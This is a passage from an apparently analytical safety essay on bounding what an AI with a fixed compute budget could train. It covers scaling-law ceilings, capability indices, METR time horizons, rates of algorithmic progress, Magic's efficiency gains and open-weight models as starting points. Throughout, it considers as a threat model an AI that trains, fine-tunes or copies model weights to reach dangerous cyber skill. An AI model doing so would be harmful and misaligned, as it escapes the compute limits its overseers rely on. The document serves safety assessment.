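The curve starts near $y_0$, rises, and levels off near $y_0+H$. The condition on $b$ means that more compute never lowers it. An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the data, so they used quantile regression, which can place a curve near the top. For a model whose score is $r=y-q(z)$ above the curve, or below it if $r$ is negative, the penalty is

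$$\rho(r)=\max(0.98\,r,\,-0.02\,r).$$

A model above the curve is therefore penalised 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Minimising the total penalty (in practice, a slightly smoothed version of it) raises the curve until only about 2% of the models are above it. A more flexible curve did no better on later models.

These are the boundaries at $10^{24}$ FLOP, or about $2.1 million of compute.

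| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.828 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 0.700 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects | 0.563 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 0.539 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | 0.535 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.424 |

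To see whether such boundaries last, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted the sigmoid on each period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models at or below the sigmoid stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is good for planning but less comforting for a safety case, because a two-point shortfall would mean that 4% of newer models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share differed from 98% by 2.2 points with the sigmoid and by 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored compute.

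The newly tested models extend the check to March 2026 and to model families that the leaderboard never covered. The old boundaries still held for the best of these models on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had moved up, mostly among models trained with a lot of compute.

Another of their fits estimates the boundary from a model's number of parameters and release date, and it shows how large the change in mathematics was. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Part of the rise may reflect more compute, because developers have been training small models on more and more text. An assessor who had bounded mathematical ability from the early 13-billion-parameter models would still have been badly wrong within a few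 years. The figure of 0.539 in the table is not a safe ceiling either, because it comes from a single curve through models from different periods.

Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training adds little there, but they fall far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. It is unclear which pattern dangerous skills will follow more closely. Hacking seems closer to mathematics, because an agent can check its own attempts and learn from the ones that work, so the boundary for a cyber skill could move quickly. Some biological risks may depend more on knowledge.

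### Why the true ceiling may be higher

Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves to models that people happened to build and report. They warn that the true boundary could be higher than their estimate if a model family or recipe that is rare in their data consistently does better with the same compute. This is a serious limitation for a training bound, which has to cover any model the AI could build.

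Zhang and colleagues designed the method to give developers a cautious estimate of what a budget can reliably achieve, which means a low estimate, whereas a cautious estimate for a safety assessor is a high one. They chose the 98th percentile over the best score partly because a single lucky or contaminated model can set the record. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Level 5, while the next best models built on that base reached only 0.36 and 0.08. Its name begins with "Benchmaxx", and it may have learned the test questions, although Zhang and colleagues did not investigate. A developer can ignore such a model, but an assessor should test it on fresh questions, because if it still does well, it shows what its training compute can achieve.

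The compute a model can use during the test can matter just as much. The boundary for GPQA at $10^{24}$ FLOP is 0.424, but in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, models with about that much training compute reached 70% on GPQA-diamond, a subset of the same questions, when they could use enough tokens. Newer recipes may explain some of the difference, but the leaderboard's standard procedure also allows models far fewer tokens for reasoning. A ceiling of 0.424 would therefore be far too low for a bound that assumes a large inference budget.

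The curves count only the base model's pretraining compute. Every post-trained model on the leaderboard took more compute than that to train, and some may also have learned from the outputs of stronger models. Since the budget $C$ must cover all training, plotting these models at their pretraining compute overstates the attainable scores, an error on the safe side.

Evidence is probably thin for small budgets, because developers now train even small models on so much text. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, which Schaeffer and colleagues used, was trained on 3 trillion tokens. That took about $1.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP, four times the 3,000 GPU-hour budget. Within that budget, an assessor could hire good engineers to train the best model they can. The compute for one attempt costs about $9,000, and the result would be better evidence than a curve fitted mostly to larger runs. At $1 million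 a run, this is much less practical, but the assessor has more existing models to examine.

### Choosing the ability measure

So far, the ability $X$ in the bound has been a score on a single benchmark. Such scores are easy to collect for thousands of models, but none of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous skill, and their range is limited. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Two broader measures avoid some of these problems.

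The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the scores of models that have taken several of them, and a model gets a higher value for doing well on harder ones. The values mean little alone, but fitted curves convert them into expected benchmark scores. For example, GPT-5 nano at its high setting has a value of 139 and solves 8% of a private set of FrontierMath problems, which are very hard mathematics questions. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has a value of 142 and solves 19%.

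The Epoch Capabilities Index could show whether a trained model would be roughly as capable as some known model, and it remains useful when individual benchmarks saturate. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges gaps in the data that matter for a training bound. Training compute is often unknown for closed models, and coverage of smaller models is patchy because Epoch mostly tests leading ones.

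Some also object to putting ability on a single scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points need not mean the same thing at different levels. This matters little for a bound, which only has to place models above or below a threshold. A more important objection is that models differ in the kinds of ability they have. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to four separate skills, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models.

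Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores across their benchmarks, but only one clearly rose with compute. This suggests that a compute limit constrains a model's general ability much more than its strengths in particular areas. A model could be dangerous in one area yet score low on the overall index, so a limit on the index would miss it.

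METR's time horizon, the other broad measure, is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This is closer to what an assessor wants to know, because the length of a dangerous task is often easy to estimate, such as the estimated 20 hours for "The Last Ones".

There is also some evidence on how time horizons depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays about the same. They estimated that the time horizon $Y$ grows as

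$$Y\propto C^{0.454},$$

so ten times the compute makes it about 2.8 times longer. Suppose that a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP has a time horizon of two hours (an invented figure). The same recipe with $10^{22}$ FLOP would then give about 15 minutes.

A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation that remained once each combination of model family and test had its own starting level, and 95% after a correction for models trained on more or less data than is optimal. However, the data cover only two families and show some sign that growth slows at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider them decisive. They estimated many of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does. The slope also describes typical models in a family, whereas a bound should be based on the best ones.

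Time horizons are also noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the tests have only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes the results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. With the slope above, that is a factor of 4.6 in compute in either direction. The uncertainty is greater for the strongest models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

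Saturation is less of a problem for a training bound, because a model trained on a small budget will usually be well below the leading ones, in the range where METR has plenty of tasks. The shortage of long tasks matters more for the threshold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so there is little evidence about what a model with a horizon of 20 hours can do. The horizon at 50% success also understates what an attacker can do with many tries. A horizon at 10% success would be longer and a better basis for a bound.

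It seems best to define $X$ by performance on proxy tasks for the harm in question and to use the broad measures to decide which models to test. The company with $10^{22}$ FLOP would list models trained with up to that much compute, choose those that do best on benchmarks or stand out in cyber skills, and run them on "The Last Ones" with the full 100 million tokens. The test should also record how far each model gets through the attack. If it records only pass or fail and every model fails, the company can't tell how close they came or judge whether a better recipe could close the gap.

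## Correcting for better algorithms

Scaling laws and capability boundaries describe what people achieved with the recipes they tried. If a developer trains a model to some level of ability with $10^{23}$ FLOP, a better recipe might still reach that level with $10^{22}$. Let $R(X)$ be the least compute with which any recipe, known or unknown, produces a model of ability $X$. Training a model to ability $X$ with compute $C$ shows that $R(X)\le C$, but ruling out $X$ within a budget $B$ requires showing that $R(X)>B$. No collection of trained models can establish this, because each new success can only lower the known upper limit on $R(X)$.

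According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a fitted law assumes a fixed family of architectures, distribution of training data, and training recipe, including the optimiser and the procedure for choosing hyperparameters. If any of these changes, the fitted constants change too. For a similar reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as "a local empirical model" and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

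A ceiling therefore also requires assuming that no untried training recipe beats the tried ones by more than some factor. Theory, physics or a comparison with the human brain might support that assumption. Otherwise the assessor has to estimate the factor from how much recipes have improved so far.

### Limits from theory, the brain and physics

Theory gives a floor on loss, the $E$ in the Chinchilla law. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) describes such a floor for noisy data, where loss can at best fall to the data's intrinsic entropy. No recipe can beat this floor on the same text, but it only limits what unlimited compute could achieve. To bound what a limited budget could train, an assessor would need a theorem giving the minimum number of examples or operations needed to learn a skill such as breaking into a network. Nobody seems to have one, and it would be hard to prove because the minimum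 depends on what the learner starts with. An AI that writes its own training code and data could build much of the skill into them beforehand.

The brain is a more concrete comparison. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts a human lifetime of learning at about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Some people become expert hackers, so if the estimate is right, $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough to learn expert hacking with the brain's algorithms. The estimate leaves out the compute evolution used to find those algorithms, but that compute isn't needed to use them.

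So the brain is one more example of what is attainable, and less compute might still be enough. Forethought's reasons for expecting this are that people spend little of their lives on focused study and that evolution had to work within biological constraints. It estimates that better software could multiply the value of a given amount of compute by about $10^{12}$. About five of these orders of magnitude are the gap between the brain and a model trained with $10^{29}$ FLOP, and the rest would come from improving on the brain. The estimate comes from a rough research note and could be far off, but a ceiling a trillion times above the budget would not rule out any models.

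Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. From this, Forethought derives a maximum of about $3\times10^{19}$ FLOP per joule for ordinary computing. At that efficiency, $10^{22}$ FLOP would take about 330 joules, which a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in a sixth of a second. Landauer's limit constrains how many FLOP a budget can buy, which is the first premise of a training bound, but not how much ability a training recipe can get out of each FLOP.

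Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a method for forecasting when AI will transform the economy, looks more promising because it derives a compute requirement from a scaling law. The smaller the gap between a model's loss and $E$, the closer its text is to human text, and the more of it a judge has to read before telling the model from a human expert. Epoch AI uses the length of a scientific paper to choose how much text the judge should be able to read and still fail, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It then adjusts for human judges needing more text than an ideal judge, by a factor with a median of 53. The Chinchilla law gives the compute needed to reach a low enough loss. A model that passes for a scientist over a whole paper can presumably do a scientist's written work, so that much compute should suffice.

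Epoch AI calls the result a "soft-upper bound" on the compute required, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text. The bound is useful to a forecaster, since it suggests the latest date by which such AI should arrive if compute keeps growing. A safety assessor needs a lower bound, because a dangerous ability that takes at most $10^{30}$ FLOP might take only $10^{22}$. Epoch thought its bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if current methods stay dominant. An assessor could subtract those few orders of magnitude to get a crude minimum, but "a few" is itself a judgement about untried methods, so the argument would be circular.

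### Compute-equivalent gain

None of these limits is tight enough to use, so the assessor has to estimate how much better an available recipe could be than the known ones. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better recipe reduces the compute needed to match a reference recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute instead of a single number. The gain of recipe $A'$ over recipe $A$ is the function $f$ for which training with $A$ on $C$ FLOP and training with $A'$ on $C/f(C)$ FLOP produce models that perform equally well. If $f(10^{23})=10$, for example, the new recipe needs $10^{22}$ FLOP to match the old one at $10^{23}$.

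An assessor usually starts from the other end. The budget $C$ is what the AI can spend with the new recipe, and the assessor wants the effective compute $C^*$, meaning the amount the reference recipe would need to do as well. It satisfies

$$\frac{C^*}{f(C^*)}=C.$$

If $f$ is a constant $k$, then the effective compute is $C^*=kC$. If $f$ grows with compute, the assessor has to evaluate it at $C^*$, because evaluating it at $C$ underestimates the effective compute.

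The switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule shows how much $f$ can vary. The table applies the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive for this switch to the four budgets used earlier.

| Compute spent under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Same budget in chip time or money | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4\times10^{19}$ | 10 GPU-hours | 1.0 |
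| $4.3\times10^{21}$ | 3,000 GPU-hours | 2.7 |
| $4.8\times10^{23}$ | $1 million | 13 |
| $4.8\times10^{24}$ | $10 million | 34 |

The exact gains are doubtful because the formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which were inaccurate. But the same discovery clearly helps more at larger budgets, from not at all for someone with ten GPU-hours to a great deal for someone with $10 million. The table also shows that the gain depends on where $f$ is evaluated. A trainer who spends $4.3\times10^{21}$ FLOP under the Chinchilla rule matches a Kaplan-style run of about $1.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a gain of 4.0. Evaluating $f$ at the trainer's budget would instead give 2.7.

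The gain also depends on what it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models of growing size, all trained with one recipe. The recipe appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an older type of network, because its advantage grows with size, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with a more recent design. An assessor should therefore measure progress against the recipes used to train the models that serve as evidence. Any model an assessor is likely to test already includes much of the progress since 2012.

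### How fast recipes improve

A bound that has to hold for a year must allow for the better training methods developed in that year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency: more people can afford a given level of performance, and each person can get better performance from a fixed budget. Training bounds have to allow for the second effect even if the AI gets no more chips.

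The published rates of algorithmic progress in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3x to 60x a year, partly because they measure different things. The best-known figure, about 3x a year, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

Another well-known estimate, also a factor of 3 a year, is about running models, not training them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running models on standard benchmarks from April 2024 and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the chips, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. In the full set of models, the price fell by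 a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores on GPQA-Diamond and 1.7 in the lowest. The factor of 3 is useful for setting the running budget in the definition of $X$, but an assessor shouldn't use it to correct the training budget.

The estimate closest to an assessor's question comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, which estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a known level of ability falls. For each level of a general ability index, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through these models gives the rate for that level. Across levels, the weighted average was about a 60-fold reduction per year and the median was 16-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to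 200-fold.

This method uses data from real models and measures ability instead of loss, but each trend line is fitted to a handful of models. Epoch AI points out that the estimated rate of improvement for one ability level was 30,000-fold a year. The rates also include gains from training on stronger models' outputs, which a training bound has to treat separately. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute to run the model.

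Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed these and other estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess is that, counting post-training, the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good training recipes at any time, and Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

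Rates this high are also hard to explain by the changes that researchers can name. At 10 times a year, training would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI notes that the two models' algorithms don't look that different. It gives two likely explanations: much better training data, and a few changes whose benefit grows with scale. Which one is right matters a lot for a small budget, because an AI could use better data at any scale but would miss much of the benefit of changes that help most in large runs.

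### Evidence that small budgets gain less

Ho and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace where this progress came from, using a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, a small version of the design behind nearly all current language models. In experiments called ablations, they replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

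Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the step that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a better way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain. Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Four changes together gave only a 1.33-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains would give about 3.5. In total, the tested innovations gave less than a 10-fold gain. Untested ones, such as better data, gave less than another 10-fold, according to an estimate based on other papers. An assessor who multiplies the gains reported in individual papers will get too high a total, both because gains overlap and because papers introducing a technique reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

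To explain the rest of the 22,000, they compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced after 2017. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each type:

$$L-1.9\propto C^{-0.093}\ \text{(Transformer)},\qquad L-1.9\propto C^{-0.067}\ \text{(LSTM)}.$$

Here 1.9 is the irreducible loss. To get within 3.4 of it, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times less. Setting the two laws equal gives

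$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{0.28},$$

so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a leading run in 2023. At that scale, the switch to an early Transformer alone accounts for a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule contributes a factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The figure they were testing, 22,000, is 6.5 times larger, and better data might explain the difference. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, by contrast, the combined factor could be as low as 20. They conclude that developers with large compute budgets have gained far more from new algorithms than those with small ones.

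The large-scale totals are very uncertain, because the LSTM runs used at most about $10^{17}$ FLOP and the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, gave totals from 485 to 35,860. The small-scale result, which is the one that matters for a small budget, doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

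Recent models already benefit from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so the remaining improvements matter most to an assessor today. The factor of 2.6 over eleven years is only about 9% a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That seems too low as a forecast, because it leaves out data, post-training and everything since 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, probably save more than the factor of 2 that Gundlach's team allowed. One study it cites estimates the saving as a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP, growing with scale.

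Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the combined effect of data and recipes at compute budgets that an AI could easily obtain. They took an openly published model design and an open dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP (slightly less than ten H100-hours), and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. This is the most direct evidence on very small budgets, and the yearly gain is far below 10 times.

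The nanochat project provides similar evidence from another small model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost $73 of computing to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly divides this reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 per year.

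### Reasons small budgets might gain more

Better data may help small models most. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas large models can take in almost anything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Patel and Han tested only general web datasets, not synthetic data (text written by a model), so an AI that chose or wrote its data for one dangerous skill might do much better than their averages.

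*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest effects of technical progress among models below the frontier. The compute needed to reach modest ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period. Only a factor of 7.5 came from improvements that all developers shared. The rest came from differences between developers, which reached a factor of 61, and differences between individual models. A training bound has to cover even extreme cases like the factor of 8,000.

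Slow past progress at small scale may partly reflect a lack of effort. Leading developers want methods that work in very large runs, so they have less reason to pursue one that helps only at $10^{21}$ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a developer with a long-term limit on compute, or an AI improving itself on fixed compute, might find algorithms that make increasingly good use of small runs. Ho, however, suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already, though a small company published one seven months later.

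### Magic's fifty-fold saving

In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), the AI company Magic compared its latest pretraining recipe with leading open-weight base models. It measured loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The test texts included private code from Magic and other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. Magic removed any test document that closely matched its own training data.

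On private code, Magic's model reached 0.202 bits per byte after training with $1.58\times10^{23}$ FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro, trained with $9.67\times10^{24}$ FLOP, reached the same loss. Based on Magic's fitted scaling curve, its recipe needs 48 times less compute than DeepSeek's to reach that loss. Magic's run cost about $0.5 million, within the $1 million budget. The reduction in compute varied a good deal with the kind of text.

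| Test text | Compute saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 127 times |
| Computer science papers | 120 times |
| Private code | 48 times |
| Engineering papers | 48 times |
| Physics papers | 29 times |
| Mathematics papers | 21 times |

Magic's recipe does worse than the best open model on some tests of local news, world knowledge and law, which the company gave low priority. An AI with one purpose would readily accept that trade-off. For a cyberattack, the relevant subjects are code and computer science, where the compute saving is 48 to 120 times. Magic didn't test the laboratory knowledge that matters for biological weapons. Its weak results on factual subjects suggest that the saving could be smaller for that knowledge, unless the trainer chose data to cover it.

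Part of the saving probably comes from how DeepSeek divided its compute between parameters and training tokens. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token), or about 675 tokens per parameter, compared with the compute-optimal 20. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal run could reach the same loss with about a third of the compute. That formula describes models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is only a rough guide. If it is about right, a factor of 3 comes from how DeepSeek divided its compute and a factor of 16 from everything else. An assessor has to allow for both, since an AI with little compute could make the same choice.

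Models with equal loss also differed in ability. Magic gave its models a short course of reinforcement learning and tested them on competition mathematics. The model that had matched DeepSeek's loss on code solved 31% of the problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%. A larger Magic model, with $1.63\times10^{24}$ FLOP of pretraining, solved 72%. The results therefore show at least a sixfold saving in pretraining compute on this test, but not a 48-fold one. Magic presumes that the other models had orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning. With more of it, Magic's smaller model might close much of the gap, so an assessor has no good reason to count on the gap remaining.

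The speed of the change is also a warning. Magic's recipe became 505 times more efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, mostly during 2026. Some of this was catching up, as the 2024 recipe was well behind the leading open models. The gains came from tens of changes to architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. To test each change, Magic trained three models spanning a factor of 100 in compute and kept the change only if the trend suggested it would help at scale. It found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. Magic didn't keep changes that seemed to help only small models, which fits the worry that methods useful only for small runs remain unexplored.

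### Choosing the correction factor

The findings of Gundlach's team and Magic are compatible. Gundlach's team studied innovations up to 2023, mostly in architecture, with tiny models. Magic compared 2026 recipes with very large models and included the effect of data. Magic's figures also fit the idea that gains grow with scale. On private code, its compute saving was 29-fold against DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was trained with $2.55\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and 48-fold against the larger V4 Pro. The saving was also greater against V4 Pro on research papers and mathematics problems. But two models from one developer are weak evidence. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the saving could be well below 48-fold, or above it if the data were chosen for one skill.

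For budgets around $10^{23}$ FLOP, a correction factor below about 50 is hard to defend if the evidence comes from leading open-weight models and the danger involves code. Magic has already achieved a saving that large, measured by loss, and the second premise, read broadly, covers any recipe the best human developers know. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the measured gain over six years was only about 15-fold, so a factor of 50 is probably higher than needed unless the trainer has unusually good data for the skill.

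The company with $10^{22}$ FLOP falls between these cases. Using 50 there as well would be prudent, because the argument that small budgets gain less rests on general-purpose data and on research aimed at large runs. The company would then have to test models trained with up to $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP instead of $10^{22}$. Under the earlier relationship between compute and time horizon, a factor of 50 makes the expected time horizon about six times longer, so the hypothetical model's 15-minute horizon would become about an hour and a half. As with the 3,000 GPU-hour budget, testing a model trained at the budget itself would be better, because it would replace the largest part of the correction with a measurement. Magic trained such a model, using $1.12\times10^{22}$ FLOP, while fitting its curve.

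Post-training can add to the correction. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the training behind early reasoning models improved their GPQA and MATH scores as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. If the models used as evidence had no such training, the assessor should retrain them with current methods or multiply the correction by a further 10. The extra factor may be too cautious for very small models because, as Forethought explains, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward unless the model sometimes succeeds.

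The correction factor must also grow with the period the claim covers. At Ho's central rate of 10 times a year, a month adds about 20%, but a year raises the company's effective compute from $5\times10^{23}$ to $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP. At the top of Ho's range, 50 times a year, it would reach $2.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP, more than DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. For the $1 million budget, multiplying by the factor of 50 and then by 10 for a year of progress at the central rate gives $2.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP. The largest training runs have likely passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the corrected budget is in the range of leading models and the bound excludes very little. Multiplying the two factors may count some progress twice, because catch-up rates partly reflect developers adopting methods that the best ones already had. Even so, a year-long bound on a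 $1 million budget looks weak, while a month-long bound on $10^{22}$ FLOP could still be informative.

None of these factors allows for a discovery as large as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues find that progress comes unevenly, with long periods of small refinements and a few large jumps, so an average rate is a poor guide to how much progress the worst year could bring. If their extrapolation is right, switching from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which is close to the company's budget. A correction factor of 50 chosen just before the switch would have been too small. Such jumps have been rare, and one is unlikely to happen during a bound that lasts a month unless the assessed AI can make the discovery itself. The assessor should give the second premise a probability and say which kinds of discovery would invalidate the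 bound.

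## Starting from an open-weight model

Even with the corrections for better recipes, the bound applies only if the AI trains its model from scratch. If it can download an open-weight model, the third premise of the bound fails, because the model's developer has already done the pretraining. The company's $10^{22}$ FLOP would train a model of about 9 billion parameters from scratch on about 180 billion tokens. The same compute could instead train DeepSeek V4 Pro for another 34 billion tokens, on top of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used. Even with the 50-fold correction, the run from scratch is equivalent to $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train V4 Pro.

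### What a download is worth

The table shows what it would cost to repeat each model's training at the central rate of about $2.1 million per $10^{24}$ FLOP. The compute figures for Kimi K2, Nemotron and the two DeepSeek V4 models come from Magic, which applied the $6ND$ formula to their active parameters. The others are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Open-weight model | Compute (FLOP) | Cost to repeat | Multiple of the company's budget |
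|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $9.67\times10^{24}$ | $20 million | 967 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | $6.60\times10^{24}$ | $14 million | 660 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $5.8\times10^{24}$ | $12 million | 580 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $4.9\times10^{24}$ | $10 million | 490 |
| Qwen3-235B | $4.8\times10^{24}$ | $10 million | 480 |
| GLM-4.7 | $4.4\times10^{24}$ | $9 million | 440 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $4.2\times10^{24}$ | $9 million | 420 |
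| Kimi K2 | $2.95\times10^{24}$ | $6 million | 295 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.55\times10^{24}$ | $5 million | 255 |

Magic's costs suggest slightly higher prices. Magic spent about $4 million on $1.63\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and at that rate repeating V4 Pro's training would cost $24 million. Magic matched V4 Pro's loss on code for $0.5 million, but even that is more than 20 times the company's $21,000.

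The largest open model is Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as Kimi K2, the run took about $9.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP. If it used as many tokens as V4 Pro, the run took about $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP and would cost $43 million to repeat.

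At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so loading them takes at least eighteen 80-gigabyte H100s. This memory requirement gives the company only limited protection, because an AI could use more chips for less time or start from a smaller model. Seventy H100s for 100 hours provide about the same compute as ten for a month, and at 4 bits gpt-oss-120b would fit on a single H100.

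Training compute is also a poor guide to which model makes the best starting point. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with slightly less compute than gpt-oss-120b but scores 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 141, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. An assessor should choose a starting model by testing the candidates.

### Restating the bound

For an AI that can get hold of weights, the ceiling on what it can train is the larger of two quantities:

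$$U(C)=\max\Big\{\,S(C),\;\; \max_{m\in W}\big[a_m+\Delta_m(C)\big]\Big\}.$$

$S(C)$ is the ceiling for training from scratch. $W$ is the set of models whose weights the assessed AI could obtain, including itself if it can copy its own weights. For each model $m$ in $W$, $a_m$ is its ability as released, and $\Delta_m(C)$ is the most that further training with $C$ FLOP could add. The training bound holds if $U(C)$ is below the threshold $X$.

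For budgets like the company's, the second quantity will nearly always be larger. This makes part of the assessor's job easier, because only $\Delta_m$ has to be estimated. Anyone can measure $a_m$ without a scaling law by downloading the model and running it on the dangerous task with the full running budget.

The model with the best scores may not give the highest sum. On Magic's competition mathematics test, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 27% of the problems, compared with 65% for V4 Pro. Yet Magic measured a lower loss for Nemotron's base model than for V4 Pro's on worked solutions to mathematics problems (0.619 bits per byte against 0.678). Magic suspects that Nemotron had weaker post-training. If so, further training could make Nemotron perform much better than its scores suggest, and an assessor who tested only the top-scoring open model would overlook this potential.

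### How far open models trail closed ones

If the assessed AI is weaker than the best open model, a bound on what it could train adds little, since the AI could download that model and run it. The leading closed models are usually ahead of every open model, so the important questions are how far ahead they are and whether further training of an open model could close the gap.

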